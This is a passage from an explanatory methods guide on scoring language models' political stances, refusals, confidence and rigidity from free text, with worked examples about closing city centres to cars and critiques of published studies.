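| 0 | Weighs both sides and comes out even |
| −1 | Leans towards letting cars stay |
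| −2 | Recommends against closure with no major conditions |
| Declines | Refuses, changes the subject or offers no assessment |

The advice about Saturdays gets +1. Without the rubric, one reader might count the trial as support and another as a compromise.

Applying a rubric to a hundred thousand replies by hand is difficult, so a model can score them instead. One option is a classifier, a small model trained on replies that people have already labelled. It takes little compute and gives the same text the same label every time, but it may fail on text unlike its training examples. Another option is a judge model, which reads the rubric and the reply and returns a score. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GPT-4o as a judge to apply a rubric to 7,200 answers from two models, and also had people annotate answers.

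A third method needs no rubric. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, set up networks of small models that posted messages to one another about climate change, gun control and vaccines. To score each message they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. Theirs had extra training to separate texts that take opposite sides. They embedded the message, a sentence for the statement and a sentence against it, and computed

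z = sim(message, for) − sim(message, against),

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If a post about cars has a similarity of 0.71 to "City centres should be closed to private cars" and 0.46 to "It is not true that city centres should be closed to private cars", then z = 0.25.

That score of 0.25 has no fixed meaning. When Probine and colleagues reworded the two reference sentences, the messages mostly kept their order, but the scale of the scores changed. The order was also less stable for one combination of model and topic, Qwen on vaccines. If the reference sentences stay the same, these scores can therefore show that one message leans further than another, but not that a message is "a quarter of the way" to full support.

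### Replies that take no side

A model can decline to answer in many ways. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes some refusals that gave no explanation and others that cited law, company policy or safety. A rubric has to define which of these replies count as declining and how declining affects the score.

Some rubrics treat a refusal as evidence of a position. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* has a judge rate bias from 1 to 5 and counts refusing to answer as a form of bias, along with omitting key information. A high score could mean that a model repeated propaganda or that it refused to answer. The judge also records which category applied, so readers can distinguish the two.

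Comparing replies in pairs can also hide a choice about how to treat refusals. *Model Audit* tests whether models answer political questions more favourably in Chinese or in English by having a judge compare the two answers. Under the method it follows, a refusal in one language usually loses to a real answer in the other, and that loss looks like a difference in favourability. *Model Audit* drops any question that the model refused in either language. This exclusion affects the results a good deal for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 22.5% and 23.8% of the questions in one or both languages. *Model Audit* finds refusals by searching for typical phrases, so it can also drop replies that contain such a phrase but go on to take a side.

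As with refusals in a questionnaire, it is safest to report the share of replies that decline separately from the stance score.

### Checking the judge against people

To find out whether a judge reads replies as people do, a researcher has people label a sample and compares the labels. Suppose a person and a judge model sort 100 replies about cars into those that favour closure and those that don't (invented numbers):

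| | Judge: favours closure | Judge: does not |
|---|---|---|
| Person: favours closure | 65 | 15 |
| Person: does not | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 80 replies, which sounds good. But most of the replies favour closure, so the two would often agree by luck. The person chose "favours" 80% of the time and the judge 70%. If the judge had handed out its labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "favours" for 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of replies and "does not" for 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, a total of 62%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the judge covered:

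κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47.

A program that labelled every reply "favours closure" regardless of content would also agree with the person on 80 replies. Its chance agreement would be 80% too, so its kappa would be 0.

The table also shows that the judge labelled 30 replies "does not" and was wrong about half of them. It would be a poor tool for studying how often the model opposes closure, even though it labels most replies correctly.

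In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) used a small Mistral model to sort free-text replies into the four answers of the Political Compass Test. It matched human labels 87% of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.78 if chance agreement was 40%, or 0.66 if it was 62%.

On an ordered scale, plain kappa gives the same penalty for scoring a 4 as a 5 and for scoring a 1 as a 5, while weighted kappa penalises larger errors more. Many studies instead report a correlation, which ignores constant error. If a judge scored every reply one point too high, its scores would correlate perfectly with human scores, but it would label neutral replies as supportive.

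Probine and colleagues checked their scores by correlating them with human ratings of 100 messages about climate change, which Llama 3.1 agents had written early in their conversations. The ratings measured, from 1 to 5, how strongly each agent agreed that human activities cause climate change. The correlation was moderate. Messages rated 5 could be identified from their scores, but the scores for sceptical messages were noisier.

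This check reasonably supports using the scores to follow broad trends, but it is small, the researchers did the rating themselves, and the messages came from one model on one topic. The weakness with sceptical messages also matters for the study's main finding, that the agents' opinions drifted towards a value typical of the model and topic. Including that drift reduced the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%. If the scoring errors pulled sceptical messages towards the middle, part of the apparent drift would come from the scoring. More human ratings of sceptical agents' messages would show how much.

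Some researchers check a model judge against a second model, which is cheaper than using human raters. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded how even-handedly models treated paired political requests, and GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Inspection showed that GPT-5 had sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

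Disagreement like this does more harm than random error, which would affect all the models' scores about equally. An error tied to one model's style moves that model up or down the ranking. The choice of judge can also distort the ranking. In the study that *Model Audit* builds on, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, so any difference between the two families could partly come from the judges. Even if two judges agreed, they could both be wrong, since they may share a mistake. A researcher who wants to compare models needs human labels for each model, and for each language if she uses several.

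How well people agree with one another also matters. If two careful readers reach a kappa of only 0.5 on the council advice, a judge with a kappa of 0.47 is nearly as good as a third reader, and the rubric needs work rather than the judge.

### Credence from yes and no

Confidence needs a claim that is true or false, so the researcher turns from the policy to a factual claim behind it: closing a city centre to cars cuts air pollution there. Hofweber and colleagues derive a credence from the model's probabilities for its reply to "Is it the case that …?". They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and do the same for dissenting. The credence is

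cr(p) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.54 to assenting to a claim, 0.18 to dissenting and 0.28 to anything else, such as "As an AI", its credence in the claim is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75. Using 0.54 alone would treat every evasive reply as doubt about the claim. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice.

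The assenting replies exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure that". A model should say it is sure only when its credence is high, and researchers can't test whether it does if the phrase already counts towards the measured credence.

Like any rescaled probability, the ratio doesn't show how often the model evades the question. Probabilities of 0.03 for assenting and 0.01 for dissenting would also give 0.75. To test whether the ratio behaves like a degree of belief, the researcher can ask the model whether pollution stays the same or rises after a closure, which covers every case that the first claim excludes. The credence should now be 0.25. If it is 0.40, the two credences add up to 1.15, and at least one of them reflects the form of the question.

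Hofweber and colleagues note that their formula measures only revealed belief, so it fails for a model that can lie. Classifiers meant to detect truth from a model's internal activations are an attempt to avoid this limitation, but they have problems of their own.

### Strong agreement with a policy is not high credence

The researcher can also put the car statement itself into the formula. She asks "Should city centres be closed to private cars?" and again gets 0.75, but it is no longer clear what the 75% confidence refers to.

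Air monitors could test the claim that closure cuts pollution, but whether to support the policy also depends on how much clean air matters compared with easy access to shops. One model may have a credence of 0.95 that closure cuts pollution and still oppose closure, because it gives more weight to people who can't walk far. Another may strongly support closure with a credence of only 0.60, because even a fair chance of cleaner air seems worth the inconvenience. Ranking the two models by their support for the policy would therefore get the order of their confidence in the factual claim wrong.

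The probability of a "yes" doesn't measure the strength of support. Suppose the question is whether closure would be *slightly* better than leaving things as they are. A model with a mild but settled preference should say yes almost every time, so its assent ratio would be close to 1 even though its stance is barely above neutral. The researcher therefore needs a stance score for the policy and separate credences for the factual claims behind it.

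### Four measures of confidence

Token probabilities are one of four common sources for a confidence score. Here they are for the pollution claim, with invented results:

| Measure | Result | What it captures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated: "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" | 85 | The number a model writes when asked for one | A habit of giving high, round numbers |
| Worded: "Closure will probably cut pollution" | 0.69 | How sure a reader would think the model is | Politeness, house style, differences between readers |
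| Sampled: ten replies, each with reasons | 0.90 | How steadily the model reaches the same conclusion | Training that makes replies repetitive |
| Token probabilities for yes and no | 0.75 | How far the model leans towards assenting before it has written anything | Question wording and evasive replies |

A stated percentage can also express something other than how strongly a model believes a claim. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish believing a claim with 99% credence from believing that its chance is 99%. A model might also write "50%" because it is certain that half of all closures cut pollution.

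Sampling bare yes-or-no answers adds little to the token probabilities, since at a temperature of 1 the share of yeses estimates the ratio those probabilities already give. Sampling becomes a separate measure when the model explains itself each time, because it can then reach its conclusion through different reasoning.

To score wording, researchers need to know how confident a phrase sounds to people. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had five people rate the confidence of each of 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100. They then trained a small classifier to predict the average rating. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 points, while GPT-5's were off by about 17 with the prompt that earlier studies had used.

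The 7-point figure makes the classifier look better than it is, because Tao and colleagues first removed ratings that were far from the typical one for a sentence's intended level of confidence. This left only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, and the test used the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three. Many of the removed ratings may have been careless, but some probably reflected honest disagreement. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30 and 70 would both be reasonable ratings for "I believe the answer is apple".

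They then compared the measures on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The figures below are the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. They counted declining to answer as zero confidence.

| Model | Worded, ordinary prompt | Worded, told to hedge when unsure | Stated number | Agreement among samples |
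|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

No measure was best for every model. GPT-5's stated confidence numbers separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but its hedging barely did. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse pattern when the prompt told it to hedge. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the pattern may have changed. But a researcher who reports "the model's confidence" from one measure could well have reached the opposite conclusion with another.

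### Whether the wording matches the model's own uncertainty

Tao and colleagues asked whether models are more often right when they are more confident. That is a different question from whether a model's words match its own uncertainty, which researchers call faithful expression of uncertainty. A model that is sure of a false claim and states it firmly still expresses its uncertainty faithfully.

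Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied this in reasoning models, which write out long working, called a trace, before they answer. They split each trace into steps. For every step s, a judge model rated its decisiveness D from 0 to 1 by its wording. They estimated the model's internal confidence C, also from 0 to 1, and computed

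F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|.

If a step reads "closure will definitely cut pollution" and scores D = 0.95 while C = 0.60, then F = 0.65.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with rated examples. Its scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings for short hedged answers, and less strongly for longer texts. The scale is hard to interpret because similar hedges have very different ratings in some of the examples. A sentence saying that a footballer was "probably" born in a certain town is rated 0.689, while one saying that certain losses "are likely to play key roles" in evolution is rated 0.267. The difference must reflect something else about the sentences or the people who rated them.

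Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways. The first averages the token probabilities in a step and carries forward some confidence from the step before, using the model's activations to link the two. The second measures how concentrated the probabilities are on the leading candidate for each next token. For the third, they had the model write the next step ten more times from the same point and counted how many versions agreed with the original.

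The two reasoning models studied most closely, a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B, had average faithfulness scores between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model and the estimate. The confidence they expressed in words therefore differed from their internal confidence by 0.22 to 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training a model to reason widened the gap. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary assistants with versions trained further on long reasoning traces. These are the results on graduate-level science questions, with the first estimate of confidence:

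| Model | Decisiveness of wording | Internal confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.841 | −0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.463 | 0.888 | −0.425 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.911 | +0.048 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.925 | −0.341 |

The reasoning versions wrote about ten times as much, with a lot of hesitation and self-correction, but their internal confidence rose slightly. They had learned to express doubt without becoming less confident, so scoring confidence from the hesitation in their traces would underestimate it.

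The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its exact size, because D and C are on different scales. The second estimate averages the negative logarithms of the five highest token probabilities and divides by 8. Its lowest possible value is ln 5 / 8 = 0.20, which occurs when the five tokens are equally likely and a reader would call the model completely unsure. Dividing by 10 instead of 8 would change every gap. Rank correlations avoid this problem, but they depended heavily on which confidence estimate was used. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the second estimate and at only 0.10 with agreement among resampled steps, so there may be no single internal confidence for the words to match.

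A faithful model can also be badly overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the distilled DeepSeek got 6.3% of answers right. The decisiveness of its wording averaged 0.68, close to the three estimates of its internal confidence (0.65 to 0.73), and all four figures were far above its accuracy.

The two studies seem to disagree about remedies. Tao and colleagues found that telling models to hedge when unsure made their wording more informative, and that GPT-5 hedged better with more reasoning. Gani and colleagues found that prompts asking for honest uncertainty made almost no difference to faithfulness, and that reasoning training reduced it. These findings can both be true because Tao and colleagues scored final answers against the facts, while Gani and colleagues scored every step of the working against the model's own probabilities. A model may well use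 hesitant wording in its working and then hedge its final answer sensibly.

### When there is no right answer

Researchers can check a model's confidence against its accuracy only when they know the correct answers. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred factual claims, about eighty should be true. Its view on closing city centres can't be scored this way, although researchers can still check the factual claims behind it, such as those about pollution. For the policy itself, they can only test consistency, such as whether the credences for opposite claims add up to 1 and whether firmly worded answers are more stable.

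Faithfulness can be measured without an answer key, so in principle the measure can be applied to contested questions. But Gani and colleagues used only questions with right answers, and in policy advice hedged wording can express something other than doubt. "Many residents would disagree" describes residents' views, and a model could write it with no doubt about its own recommendation. "Closure is right if the buses run every ten minutes" is a firm view with a condition. A judge told to look for hedging may score both as unsure. It may also take forceful language as a sign of dogmatism, which belongs to rigidity and needs a separate score.

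Replies that decline to answer are the most troublesome to score because contested questions provoke so many of them. Gani and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to give maximum decisiveness to a reply that avoids the question, and one of its examples rates "not enough information" at 1.0. Tao and colleagues told their human raters to give refusals a 0. A model that replied "I don't take positions on transport policy" would therefore be scored as completely confident by the first method and completely unsure by the second.

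Agreement among samples is also harder to interpret on car policy than on factual questions, where a researcher can check whether steady answers are usually right. Without that check, it is harder to tell a settled view from the repetition that Jang and colleagues traced to training.

### What ticked boxes miss

Despite these difficulties, free text contains information that a number from 1 to 5 cannot. In *LLM Tropes*, an early large study of free text, Wright and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to six open models and had each answer as 21 different kinds of person, such as an 81-year-old or someone on the far left. They used ten instructions to choose an option and explain it, and ten to write freely, and collected 156,240 replies in total.

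The two formats often led to different stances. Llama 3 tended to agree with the statements when it had to tick an option. When it wrote freely, it more often disagreed, refused or stayed neutral. The gap between formats also depended on the persona, so a correction made for the default assistant would not work for other personas.

Wright and colleagues then looked for recurring arguments, which they called tropes. They split the replies into about 570,000 sentences and separated those in supporting replies from those in opposing ones, because they thought the same argument was unlikely to serve both sides of a statement. They then grouped sentences with similar embeddings and discarded the roughly 95% that fell outside any useful group. They took the most central sentence of each remaining group and had a model remove those that gave no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition".

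Different models repeated similar justifications, sometimes even when their stances differed. For the car statement, one reply might support closure "once there are good buses" and another oppose it "until there are good buses". On a tick-box scale, they would score 4 and 2, although both would give a council much the same advice. Two models could also both tick 4, one to protect children's lungs and the other to raise property values, and then disagree when the council asked about a poorer district. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so their particular arguments are mainly of historical interest, but the method still works for newer models.

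*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), published by the testing company Vals AI in October, scores free-text answers from 25 models from China, the United States and four other countries. The models answered hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in English, Russian, Spanish, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Each model's score ranges from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). Mixed answers always count as 0, but readers can choose whether refusals count as 0, count as +1 or are excluded.

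The way refusals are scored can change whether a model appears to support or oppose the official position. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 favour the official position, 40 are critical, 10 are mixed and 20 are refusals. If refusals count as 0, the model scores (30 − 40) / 100 = −0.10. If they are excluded, it scores −10 / 80 = −0.125. If they count as support for the official position, it scores (30 + 20 − 40) / 100 = +0.10.

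In the real results, Chinese models leaned towards official positions more through their answers than through refusals. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but most other recent Chinese models rarely did. They often endorsed the official line, though some were openly critical. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger for Chinese models. Telling models that they were working for a US company generally made them less favourable to China.

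Ozerov also forced the models to give structured yes-or-no answers. The results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what response the tester expected. This adds to the earlier evidence against forced choice, because it suggests that the format can make a question look like a test.

A score of zero on this scale does not mean that a model is neutral. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, presents the Chinese government in a good light by Western liberal standards, or sides with government authority. Some questions are factual, so an accurate answer counts as pro-China when the official position is true and as critical when it is false. An accurate model would score below zero on a set of questions mostly about censorship, and might score above zero on a set about high-speed rail. Differences between languages for the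 same model are therefore better evidence than any single score, because the questions stay the same.

Some models used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, even in routine tasks that touched on politics only indirectly and didn't ask for an opinion. OpenAI's most recent image model did the same. A questionnaire would miss this, as would a rubric that scores only the side a reply takes. To catch it, a rubric has to cover the terms a model uses as well as the opinions it gives.

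## Scoring rigidity from the text alone

A reply that recommends closing the city centre may treat the question as settled or leave room for a change of mind. Rigidity is how little a position moves, which a single text can't show, so scorers have to look for signs that the writer would resist changing their mind. Most of these signs come from research on people, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what counts as rigidity.

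### How psychologists measure rigidity in people

The oldest method is a questionnaire. Milton Rokeach described dogmatism as a closed way of holding beliefs, whatever the beliefs are. The best-known version of his scale has 40 statements, and agreeing with any of them counts as dogmatic, so someone who agrees with everything gets the highest possible score. Bob Altemeyer's later scale has 20 statements, and on half of them disagreeing counts as dogmatic. It measures a narrower trait, which is unjustified certainty that a person is unlikely to give up.

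Both scales rely on people's self-descriptions, and a model's self-description may be even less informative. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared how models and human experts assess these disorders, and gave both groups a questionnaire on intellectual humility, the readiness to admit one may be wrong. The models averaged 41.43 and the experts 29.03, but respondents who rated themselves humbler did not make more consistent decisions in either group. The models' scores also varied so little (a standard deviation of 1.99, compared with 8.05 for the experts) that they could hardly have predicted anything.

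Integrative complexity avoids self-description. Trained readers score a text from 1 to 7 for whether it recognises several perspectives (differentiation) and how far it connects them (integration). The levels below follow the summary by Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, with invented examples:

| Level | What the reader looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
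| 1 | One view only | "Cars ruin city centres." |
| 2 | Some sign that other views exist | "Cars ruin city centres, though some drivers disagree." |
| 3 | At least two views, stated | "Closure cleans the air. It also shuts out people who can't walk far." |
| 4 | A hint of a connection | The same, plus "A lot depends on the buses." |
| 5 | A connection that produces a new view | "Door-to-door buses would let those people in, so the buses should come first." |
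| 6 | A high level of integration | A plan that ties buses, parking income and shop rents together |
| 7 | An overarching view that explains how the alternatives relate | A principle for sharing street space that explains when each side is right |

Researchers have scored diplomatic messages this way to predict whether a crisis would end in conflict. Low scores are associated with inflexible thinking, but a high score does not mean the writer would change position. An adviser who has worked out how buses, rents and clean air affect one another could score 6 and still refuse to consider further arguments.

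A more direct method is to give people evidence and record how much their beliefs change. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) chose this method in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. The team included rivals who had published on different sides of a dispute over whether conservatives, extremists or no political group in particular are more rigid. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from the literature and removed every one that any of the rivals considered flawed, confounded with something else or not a measure of rigidity, which left only belief updating.

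In two studies, a total of 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read a piece of supporting evidence and rated the statements again. One statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart favoured Republican governors. The researchers defined rigidity as moving less towards the evidence, with movement measured on a scale from −100 to 100. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 0.95 points less movement for general conservatism and 1.53 points less for general political extremity.

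Earlier studies, many of which used questionnaires, found much larger links between conservatism and rigidity. If the questionnaires and the updating task measured the same thing, they should relate to politics in roughly the same way. Part of the gap may exist because the rival researchers took care to balance their materials, and Bowes and colleagues cite a criticism that many dogmatism items have ideological content. Even so, it seems safer to treat self-described dogmatism, complex writing and resistance to evidence as three separate constructs.

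Differences between people accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in updating, so how far someone moved on one statement only weakly predicted how far they moved on the next. A single rigidity score for a model therefore needs evidence that the model is similarly rigid across topics. The task also has a ceiling, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points.

The only measure of rigidity that all the rivals accepted compares an answer given before the evidence with one given after it. A score from a single text can at best predict the difference between them.

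### Counting certain and tentative words

The simplest text score counts words such as "always" and "possibly", on the theory that dogmatic people express more certainty. *Identifying Dogmatism in Social Media* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) tested this idea on 5,000 Reddit comments of 300 to 400 characters. Three paid workers read each comment, imagined that they held a different, well-informed opinion, and rated from 1 to 5 how hard it would be to have a constructive conversation with the comment's author.

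The researchers compared the quarter of comments with the highest ratings with the quarter with the lowest. For each kind of word they computed an odds ratio, which is above 1 if dogmatic comments use such words more:

| Kind of word | Examples | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | always, never | 1.33 or 1.52 |
| Tentativeness | possibly, might | 0.88 |
| Insight | think, believe | 0.83 |
| First person singular | I | 0.68 or 0.46 |
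| Second person | you | 2.18 |
| Third person plural | they | 1.63 |
| Negative emotion | arrogant | 2.32 or 2.09 |
| Swearing | | 3.80 |

(Where there are two figures, the first is from the paper's table of results and the second from its text.)

The differences in certainty and tentativeness may be clear over thousands of comments, but they are too small to classify a single one. If 2% of the words in undogmatic comments express certainty, an odds ratio of 1.33 would raise this to 2.6% in dogmatic comments. A 60-word dogmatic comment would then contain an average of 1.6 such words, compared with 1.2 in an undogmatic one.

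Swearing, negative emotion and the word "you" separate the groups far better, but these are mostly signs of hostility. Workers had instructions to give a 5 to authors who were likely to ignore or insult them, so the ratings mix closed-mindedness with rudeness. This may matter little on Reddit, where the two probably go together. But developers train assistants to be polite, so an assistant could be completely rigid and still score as undogmatic.

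The workers also disagreed about all but the clearest cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 overall and 0.69 for the top and bottom quarters together, but agreement on the middle half was no better than chance. Fast and Horvitz therefore trained and tested their classifier on the extremes only. Given one dogmatic and one undogmatic comment, it scored the dogmatic one higher 88% of the time on Reddit and 79% on *New York Times* comments. Most of an assistant's replies about city centres would probably fall in the middle, where the workers did not reliably agree.

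Word counts can also get the order wrong. Here are two invented answers that both recommend closing the centre:

> I think the council should probably close the centre to private cars. Shopkeepers may perhaps complain, but that seems to be habit, and I believe no trial or traffic study could give us a reason to reconsider.

> The council should definitely close the centre to private cars. The air there is always foul by noon. But shopkeepers know their trade, and if takings fall in every month of the first year, closure has clearly failed and the cars should return.

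The first answer is closed because it dismisses the shopkeepers and rules out all future evidence. The second is open because it says what would show that the advice was wrong. The score is the number of certain words minus the number of tentative ones, per 100 words. The closed answer has four tentative words ("probably", "may", "perhaps", "seems") and no certain ones in 37 words, so it scores −10.8. The open answer has four certain words ("definitely", "always", "every", "clearly") and one tentative word ("if") in 43 words, so it scores +7.0.

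The count therefore makes the open answer look dogmatic. It scores "always foul by noon", a firm claim about the air, the same way as a refusal to reconsider. It also gives "if" the same weight as "perhaps", although "if" introduces the one condition under which the advice would change.

### Automating integrative complexity

A trained reader would probably give the closed answer a 1 or 2, because it mentions the shopkeepers only to dismiss them, and the open answer a 3 or 4. But readers need several weeks of training, and according to the scoring manual, no simple counting system can replace them.

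Researchers have still tried to automate the scoring with AutoIC, a program that adds up weighted words and phrases that suggest differentiation or integration. *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* reports that it distinguished fourteen classic works of philosophy from a large sample of other writing. This is encouraging, but philosophers differ from other writers in many ways, so the program could pass the test without measuring how perspectives connect.

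Robertson and colleagues argued that such programs rely too much on what people say and too little on how they say it, and they added grammatical features such as the share of adjectives. They compared their program with AutoIC on the 30 texts of the official test for human scorers. Their program had an F1 score of 0.462 and AutoIC 0.400. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the texts at a level and rarely puts other texts there. Neither program gave the correct level to any of the five texts above level 4, where writers explicitly connect perspectives.

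The newer program also treats "but", "may", "perhaps" and "seem" as signs of differentiation. The closed answer about cars contains all four words, while the open answer contains only "but". In one published example, the program gave a high score to a Reddit comment that began with "Nonsense" and then explained which valves hold air inside the body. The comment was detailed, but it did not try to understand the other side.

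### Asking a judge model

A judge model can score openness directly if the rubric describes it. For instance, a reply about cars could get one point for naming evidence that would change its advice and another for treating an opposing concern as possibly right. The closed answer gets 0 and the open answer gets 2, which ranks them correctly.

Published rubrics are less strict about style. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) asks a model to look for "close-minded absolutism", meaning strong language that ignores other perspectives. The open answer would not get this label because it takes the shopkeepers seriously. But another label covers opinions expressed in the first person and without contempt, and the closed answer could get it for saying "I think". One version of the prompt, run on GPT-4.1 mini, reached an F1 of 0.62 when sorting posts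 into humble, neutral and the opposite of humble.

Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024), in *Shadows of wisdom*, compared models such as GPT-4 with expert coders in coding 347 adults' accounts of a conflict at work for categories including intellectual humility and open-mindedness. *Chrysalis* (2025), a study of AI tutoring, cites this work as showing more than 80% agreement with human judgment. Such a model needs to be checked against people on the kind of text it will score, because an assistant's advice to a council is very different from a person's account of a conflict at work.

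### A model rating the personas it plays

Heemskerk's thesis gave Llama 3.3 70B a persona and asked it for two numbers from 1 to 7, one for whether ghosts exist and one on a scale from "strong scepticism" to "strong dogmatism". The thesis did not score any text for rigidity. The 108 full personas covered every combination of three ages, three genders, four levels of religiosity and three levels of interest in paranormal media. Each was tested with five wordings of the instruction to adopt a persona, which gave 540 pairs of scores.

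| Persona | Belief in ghosts | Rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-religious | 3.80 | 3.39 |
| Culturally religious | 5.27 | 4.60 |
| Practising | 5.27 | 4.96 |
| Devout | 6.16 | 6.20 |
| No paranormal media | 4.58 | 5.25 |
| Occasional paranormal media | 4.89 | 4.04 |
| Frequent paranormal media | 5.90 | 5.08 |

Scoring belief and rigidity separately revealed a difference that a single scale would miss. Older personas were about as likely as young adult personas to believe in ghosts, but their rigidity averaged 5.43, compared with 4.45 for the young adults.

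The rigidity scale's use of "strong scepticism" to describe low rigidity is ambiguous, though. In everyday English, a sceptic about ghosts is someone who doesn't believe in them, as the thesis notes when it criticises earlier research. A model that read the phrase this way would give disbelievers low rigidity scores whether or not they were open-minded. That might explain part of the 0.354 correlation between belief and rigidity, which came from a separate set of 115 answers by personas with a single trait or role.

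Those 115 answers also came from only 23 personas, each given five wordings of the instruction. The published 95% interval for the correlation, 0.18 to 0.50, was calculated as if all 115 answers were independent. If the five wordings usually produced similar answers, the effective sample size is closer to 23, and the interval widens to about −0.07 to 0.67.

Heemskerk also had the full personas read a ghost story, supposedly told by someone else, before they gave their scores. Average belief fell slightly, from 5.13 to 4.81, and rigidity hardly changed. A similar experiment could test the rigidity axis. If the rigidity scores are valid, personas with a 2 should change their beliefs more in response to good evidence than personas with a 6. The test would need stronger evidence than a second-hand anecdote, which is weak evidence for ghosts and which a careful person could reasonably ignore.

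Even if the personas passed, the scores would describe the personas and would not be evidence of Llama's own beliefs. The same model plays the devout believer and rates how dogmatic that believer is, so the 6.20 reflects what Llama associates with the word "devout". The scores do suit the thesis's purpose, which is to study how a model represents ghost beliefs.

### A rigidity index built by a judge model

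*The Gamma Vector* (Krug, 2026) proposes a three-part score for the models themselves. Belief inertia is how firmly a model keeps its position against a counterargument. Counterfactual openness is whether it can reason from a view it does not hold. Identity threat response is how it reacts when someone challenges its idea of itself as an AI.

The project covered over 1,700 trials in six experiments. In each trial, a model took a position on a contested topic, such as free will, and then received a counterargument. A judge model rated the reply from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and formulas turned the ratings into the three parts of the index. Although every trial included a challenge, the index depends on the judge's reading of the reply.

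The first version of the formula for belief inertia contained a branch that gave many different replies the same value, 0.15. This produced a spike containing 27.6% of the data points, which a single linear formula reduced to 0.8%. A reader who saw only the averages would not have noticed the error, but Krug disclosed it and reports that the statistically significant findings survived the correction.

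The judge in the corrected version was always Claude Sonnet, and one of the three models in the main study was Claude Sonnet 3.5. Krug had the judge score every reply twice, with a third rating if the first two were more than 3 points apart. Repeated scoring reduces random error, but any bias toward the style of the judge's own model family would affect every rating.

Krug's headline finding is that models differ in identity threat response but not in belief inertia. These are the averages from the main study, with standard deviations in brackets:

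| Part of the score | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief inertia | 0.907 (0.058) | 0.892 (0.131) | 0.808 (0.126) |
| Counterfactual openness | 0.442 (0.141) | 0.477 (0.177) | 0.614 (0.118) |
| Identity threat response | 0.243 (0.080) | 0.277 (0.138) | 0.497 (0.171) |

The share of variation that lies between models is η², the variation between their averages divided by the total variation. Krug gives 0.004 for belief inertia, which would mean practically no difference. The table implies something else. With 100 trials per model, the sum of squares is 0.57 between models and 3.60 within them, so

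η² = 0.57 / (0.57 + 3.60) = 0.14.

Claude and GPT-4o differ by about one standard deviation, which is large by convention. These figures do not support the claim that the models are equally firm, although an exact significance level would mean little because repeated trials on five topics are not fully independent. The same calculation gives 0.41 for identity threat response, but Krug reports 0.228, so both published values may come from a different set of trials. The table is consistent with the weaker claim that models differ more in identity threat response than in belief inertia.

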